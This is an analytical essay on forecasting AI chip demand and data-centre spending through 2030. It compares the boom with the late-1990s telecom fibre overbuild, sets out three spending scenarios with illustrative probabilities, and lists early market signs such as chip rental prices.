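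Nvidia has changed its own forecast much less. In November 2026 it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, which adds about $21 billion of revenue. EconoTimes reports that management credited both rising demand and more support from suppliers. Nobody can check the forecast until early 2028. It is also mainly a forecast of supply, which is easier to predict than demand.

### The telecom boom

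In the late 1990s telephone companies and their rivals laid far more optical fibre than they could use for years. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko collected the available measurements and found that it was doubling about once a year. Traffic had grown roughly as fast as claimed only in 1995 and 1996. Over three years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by about 2,000 and the measured rate by 8.

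AI has had short bursts of this kind. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Tripling every quarter would mean growing about 80-fold a year, which Epoch AI thought almost certainly could not last. At that rate revenue would have reached almost $390 billion by the end of October, but it was $81 billion.

The two booms are also similar in size. Goldman Sachs calculated in December 2025 that the hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of telecom investment in the late 1990s, and they now plan to spend slightly more.

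But telecom companies greatly overestimated how fast traffic was growing when they built their networks, while AI forecasters have mostly underestimated spending. Much of the new fibre also went unused, whereas cloud companies are turning customers away and still renting out chips from 2020. This makes it unlikely that AI companies have overbuilt so far, but it is weaker evidence about 2029, when the chips they are ordering now will be in service.

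Unused fibre could stay in the ground for decades until there was enough traffic to use it. An AI chip loses most of its value in a few years, so overbuying chips on the same scale would cost their owner more.

Financing used to be another difference, because hyperscalers paid for chips out of profits while many telecom companies borrowed, but that difference is shrinking. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that capital expenditure would take about 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, a higher share than in the dot-com boom. As of June, their capital expenditure was on track to exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

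### Small errors in growth rates

A quantity that triples every year grows 27-fold in three years, while one that doubles every year grows 8-fold. A forecaster who mistakes one rate for the other is off by a factor of more than three by the time a data centre ordered today is in full use.

Even careful measurements of growth leave forecasts uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of AI computing capacity is 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year, which compounds to between 20-fold and 69-fold over three years. Growth rates also change. Quarterly additions to capacity grew sixfold in 2023 but have grown 2.5-fold a year since then. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate for three years would have predicted a 216-fold increase, while the later rate gives 16-fold.

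Two forecasts can also differ widely even if they share the same assumptions, because one counts arithmetic operations and the other counts agents' work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists growth over the past year of 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run agents. At those rates, raw computing capacity would grow 18-fold in three years and the capacity to run agents 97-fold.

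Forecast errors are larger still for chip makers' sales, because chip makers sell only additions to the installed base and replacements. If a forecaster expects the installed base to reach 2.5 times its current size in a year and it only doubles, the base is 20% smaller than expected. Ignoring replacements, chip makers sell 100 chips for every 100 already in service instead of 150, so their sales are a third lower than expected.

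### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AI demand affects the demand it predicts, because it influences how much compute companies buy. More compute makes models more capable, which leads investors to expect more revenue and pay for more compute.

Suppose investors become more optimistic and pay for 10% more compute. The models improve, so investors add another 5% of the original amount, then 2.5%, and so on. Spending ends up 20% higher. If each step were 80% as large as the one before, instead of half, spending would end up 50% higher. Nobody has measured how strong this feedback is. It can also work in reverse, since a loss of confidence would reduce spending and slow the progress that might have restored confidence.

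Forecasters also rely on the same few companies for information. In early February 2026, Google, Amazon and Meta announced spending plans with a combined midpoint of $505 billion, compared with the $371 billion analysts had expected. Within about a week, Kindig reports, analysts raised their forecast of Nvidia's revenue by about $90 billion, or more than 27%. They had learned how much three buyers planned to spend, but little about whether users would pay for the resulting services. Su says AMD's market estimates also come largely from talking to customers. So when AMD, Nvidia and Wall Street agree, their forecasts may all be based on what the hyperscalers hope will happen.

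There is a limit to how fast this feedback can continue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the total each year, they would use about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For compute to keep quadrupling every year, capital expenditure would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. A forecast that extends either developer's past growth leaves out this limit.

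### Demand hidden by the shortage

When chips are scarce, sales equal what factories can make. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. If customers had wanted twice as many chips, sales would have been about the same.

This helps explain Dean's success. He started from how fast TSMC and the memory makers could expand and assumed that buyers would take everything they made. Forecasting supply works better than forecasting demand during a shortage, but it fails when the shortage ends, when investors most need a good forecast.

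Forecasts of supply can also be wrong. A classroom model from Stanford assumes that usable compute grows only as fast as the scarcest input. By default that input is energy, which grows 15% a year, while demand grows 310%. Real computing capacity has been growing far faster than 15%, partly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A forecaster who identifies the scarcest input must therefore also estimate how much computing power its growth will allow.

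Prices give a rough idea of how much demand went unmet. By May 2026, renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. At the old price, customers would have wanted 30% more compute than they could get if the price elasticity of demand is 1, or 14% more if it is 0.5. In August, Nvidia's customers told it they wanted about 18% more than it expected to supply over the coming year.

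Those customers may be exaggerating. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 chips and knows that suppliers will deliver only half of what it orders. It orders 200. When suppliers can deliver everything, it orders 100, so its orders halve even though it needs as many chips as before. A buyer can also order the same capacity from two suppliers and cancel whichever is slower. If such duplicates make up more than about 15% of what Nvidia's customers say they want, Nvidia can already supply everything they really need.

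No public figures show how common duplicate orders are. Take-or-pay contracts and prepayments discourage them, because the buyer has to pay for both orders. But the same demand can be counted twice even when no buyer places duplicate orders. If OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to win the same insurance company as a customer, each reserves compute to serve it. Cloud companies then have two firm contracts based on one customer's demand.

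### Forecasts of AI capability

People who study AI closely disagree by decades about how soon it will be able to do most work. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer, assuming this happens by 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predictions.

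These forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because AI could replace AI researchers long before it can do every lawyer's and manager's job, and the panel answered half a year earlier. Still, a buyer who believes the first forecast would order far more chips for 2029 than one who believes the second.

Forecasters also revise their predictions in less time than it takes to build a data centre. FutureSearch, another forecasting group, found that three of the *AI 2027* authors postponed their forecast dates during 2025 and that two of them brought theirs forward again in early 2026. At that time, one author still expected full automation of coding in 2029, and another expected it in the early 2030s. By November, the project's forecasters thought that AI would pass an even harder milestone in 2027.

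Knowing how capable AI will be is not enough to predict revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that overall measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Yet OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. In a separate survey, forecasters expected AI to score 88% on a programming test by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. They nonetheless underestimated the leading developers' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

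Forecasts likely miss in part because a new AI ability can create a kind of demand that forecasters didn't count. In *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, an investor who writes as itsericding raised his forecast in 2025 of total AI compute for 2025–2027 by an average of 53% a year. But he cut the part for language models by 18%, mainly because they were gaining users more slowly. In 2026 much of the growth came from programmers who gave agents long tasks, and one such programmer can need more compute than thousands of people asking questions.

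AMD made a similar mistake with ordinary server processors, which agents use to run programs. In November 2025 it expected that market to grow 18% a year. By August 2026 it expected more than 50% a year, and Su said supply was tight "because much of this demand was unforecast", according to CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Since nobody can predict capability well, it is better to work out demand under several scenarios than to rely on a single forecast. The table uses the demand formula to compare three scenarios. In the plateau, models stop improving but people keep finding uses for them. With steady progress, the length of time agents can work grows each year. The third scenario adds to steady progress that AI becomes a routine necessity, so the number of tasks grows faster.

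| Change per year, 2026–2030 | Plateau | Steady progress | Routine necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | × 2 | × 2 | × 2.75 |
| Tokens per task | × 1.2 | × 1.6 | × 1.6 |
| Compute per token | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |
| Computing capacity needed | × 1.2 | × 1.6 | × 2.2 |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2030 | $0.34 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $7.6 trillion |
| Assumed probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The spending figures are based on the assumptions that buyers spend $1 trillion in 2026 and capacity grows 2.5-fold that year. Computation for research and training is assumed to grow at the same rate as computation for inference, chips to last five years, and each dollar to buy 1.3 times as much computation as the year before. If progress is steady, for example, capacity grows from 100 units at the end of 2026 to 410 in 2029 and 655 in 2030. Buyers add about 246 units in 2030 and replace the 24 they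 bought in 2025. In total they buy 270 units, 4.5 times the 60 they added in 2026, but each unit costs about a third as much, so spending rises to $1.6 trillion.

Small differences in annual growth lead to large differences in spending. Spending in the third scenario is 22 times as high as in the plateau, although capacity grows less than twice as fast each year. Even in the plateau, people use far more AI in 2030 than in 2026, but spending on data centres falls by two-thirds.

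The median is $1.6 trillion, since there is a 30% chance that spending will be lower and a 20% chance that it will be higher. The mean is $2.4 trillion, about 50% more. Nearly two-thirds of the mean comes from the highest-spending scenario, which is also the least likely. If the probability of that scenario fell from 20% to 10% and the probability of steady progress rose to 60%, the mean would fall to $1.8 trillion and the median would not change.

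These probabilities are illustrative, but any plausible set has a similar problem, because spending can fall by at most 100% but can rise many times over. An analyst who publishes the most likely figure of $1.6 trillion would be $1.2 trillion too high in the plateau and $6 trillion too low in the third scenario. So even sensible forecasters can repeatedly underestimate spending by a lot during a boom. Kindig expects analysts to underestimate spending again in 2027, and she may be right, but their past errors are weak evidence for it.

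The right figure to use depends on the decision. An investor with a small stake in many companies can use the mean. A lender earns no more in the third scenario than in the second, so it should look mainly at the plateau. Chip makers and developers need the whole range, because the newsvendor rule depends on how likely each level of demand is. Suppliers may also be unable to meet the third scenario's demand by 2030, in which case chips would cost more and users would get less AI than they wanted.

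### What published forecasts assume

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, describes two versions of the next five years. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031 in the first version and 15% in the second, where its governments pursue a much more ambitious policy. In both, the world total grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts in 2031.

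The total is the same because Europe 2031 assumes that chip factories are already working near their limit, so new data centres in Europe would use chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. Europe 2031 starts from an AI Futures Project estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030 and lowers that figure because ASML can make only a limited number of its most advanced machines. It expects about 700 of these machines to be in use by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough for 390–430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031.

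Both versions assume that AI will be useful enough for somebody to buy every chip the factories make, but neither forecasts how capable AI will be. Dean says that his estimates of chip production do not depend on the rapid progress in *AI 2027*, and *Europe 2031* says the same about the forecast it builds on. The assumption fits steady progress or routine necessity, but in a plateau the number of lithography machines would hardly matter.

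Financial forecasts are much lower. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, adding 340 gigawatts would cost about $15 trillion. Kindig reports that Goldman Sachs expects total AI capital expenditure of $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. Falling costs could explain part of the gap, but the forecasters probably also disagree about how much AI people will use.

Wall Street's estimates imply that computing capacity will grow quickly even though annual spending levels off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $1.1–1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. Because chips keep improving, this spending would multiply computing capacity about sevenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. If the compute per token also halved every year, customers would have to use more than a hundred times as many tokens to keep the chips busy. That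 would be hard to reach without better models, or at least very fast adoption of existing ones.

AMD's forecast of $1.4 trillion for 2030 is more optimistic. S&P Global (2026) describes this as the market for accelerators and systems, which excludes buildings and power. If computing hardware still makes up 68% of data centre costs in 2030, total spending would be about $2.1 trillion, somewhat more than in the steady-progress scenario.

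### Early signs

Forecasters don't have to wait until 2030 to learn which scenario is closest. Some signs should appear within months:

| Sign | Plateau | Steady progress | Routine necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for a given chip | Falls much faster than 23% a year | Falls by roughly 23% a year | Holds steady or rises |
| Old chips | Stand idle or go on sale | Move to cheaper work | Stay fully booked |
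| Spending per customer | Levels off | Jumps when better models appear | Rises even between new models |
| Length of tasks agents can do | Stops growing | Keeps growing | Matters less to existing customers |

Computation gets about 23% cheaper each year, so better chips alone should lower the rent for an old chip at about that rate. Rents instead rose in early 2026, which is evidence against a plateau, at least for that period. Spending per customer between model releases is perhaps the most useful sign, because it separates the effect of wider adoption from that of better technology, but it is hard to observe while developers release new models every few months.

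A single observation can change a forecast greatly. Suppose rents for AI chips have a 70% chance of halving within a year if AI progress plateaus, 30% if it continues steadily and 10% if AI is becoming a routine necessity. If rents halved, the probability of a plateau would rise from 30% to 55%, and the probability of routine necessity would fall from 20% to 5%. The mean forecast for 2030 would drop from $2.4 trillion to $1.2 trillion, and the median from $1.6 trillion to $0.34 trillion.

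Companies' statements, orders and spending are harder to interpret. Meta has considered selling "excess capacity" to others, which could suggest a plateau, but it also says it is trying to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027. Orders can include duplicates, and this year's capital expenditure partly reflects decisions made a year or two ago.

Rents could also fall because supply had caught up with demand. Much of TSMC's new capacity will arrive in 2028 and 2029, and rents may drop then even if AI is improving quickly. Token counts would help to distinguish this from a plateau in AI progress. New supply would be the likelier cause if customers were using several times as many tokens as the year before, whereas a plateau would be likelier if token use had levelled off.
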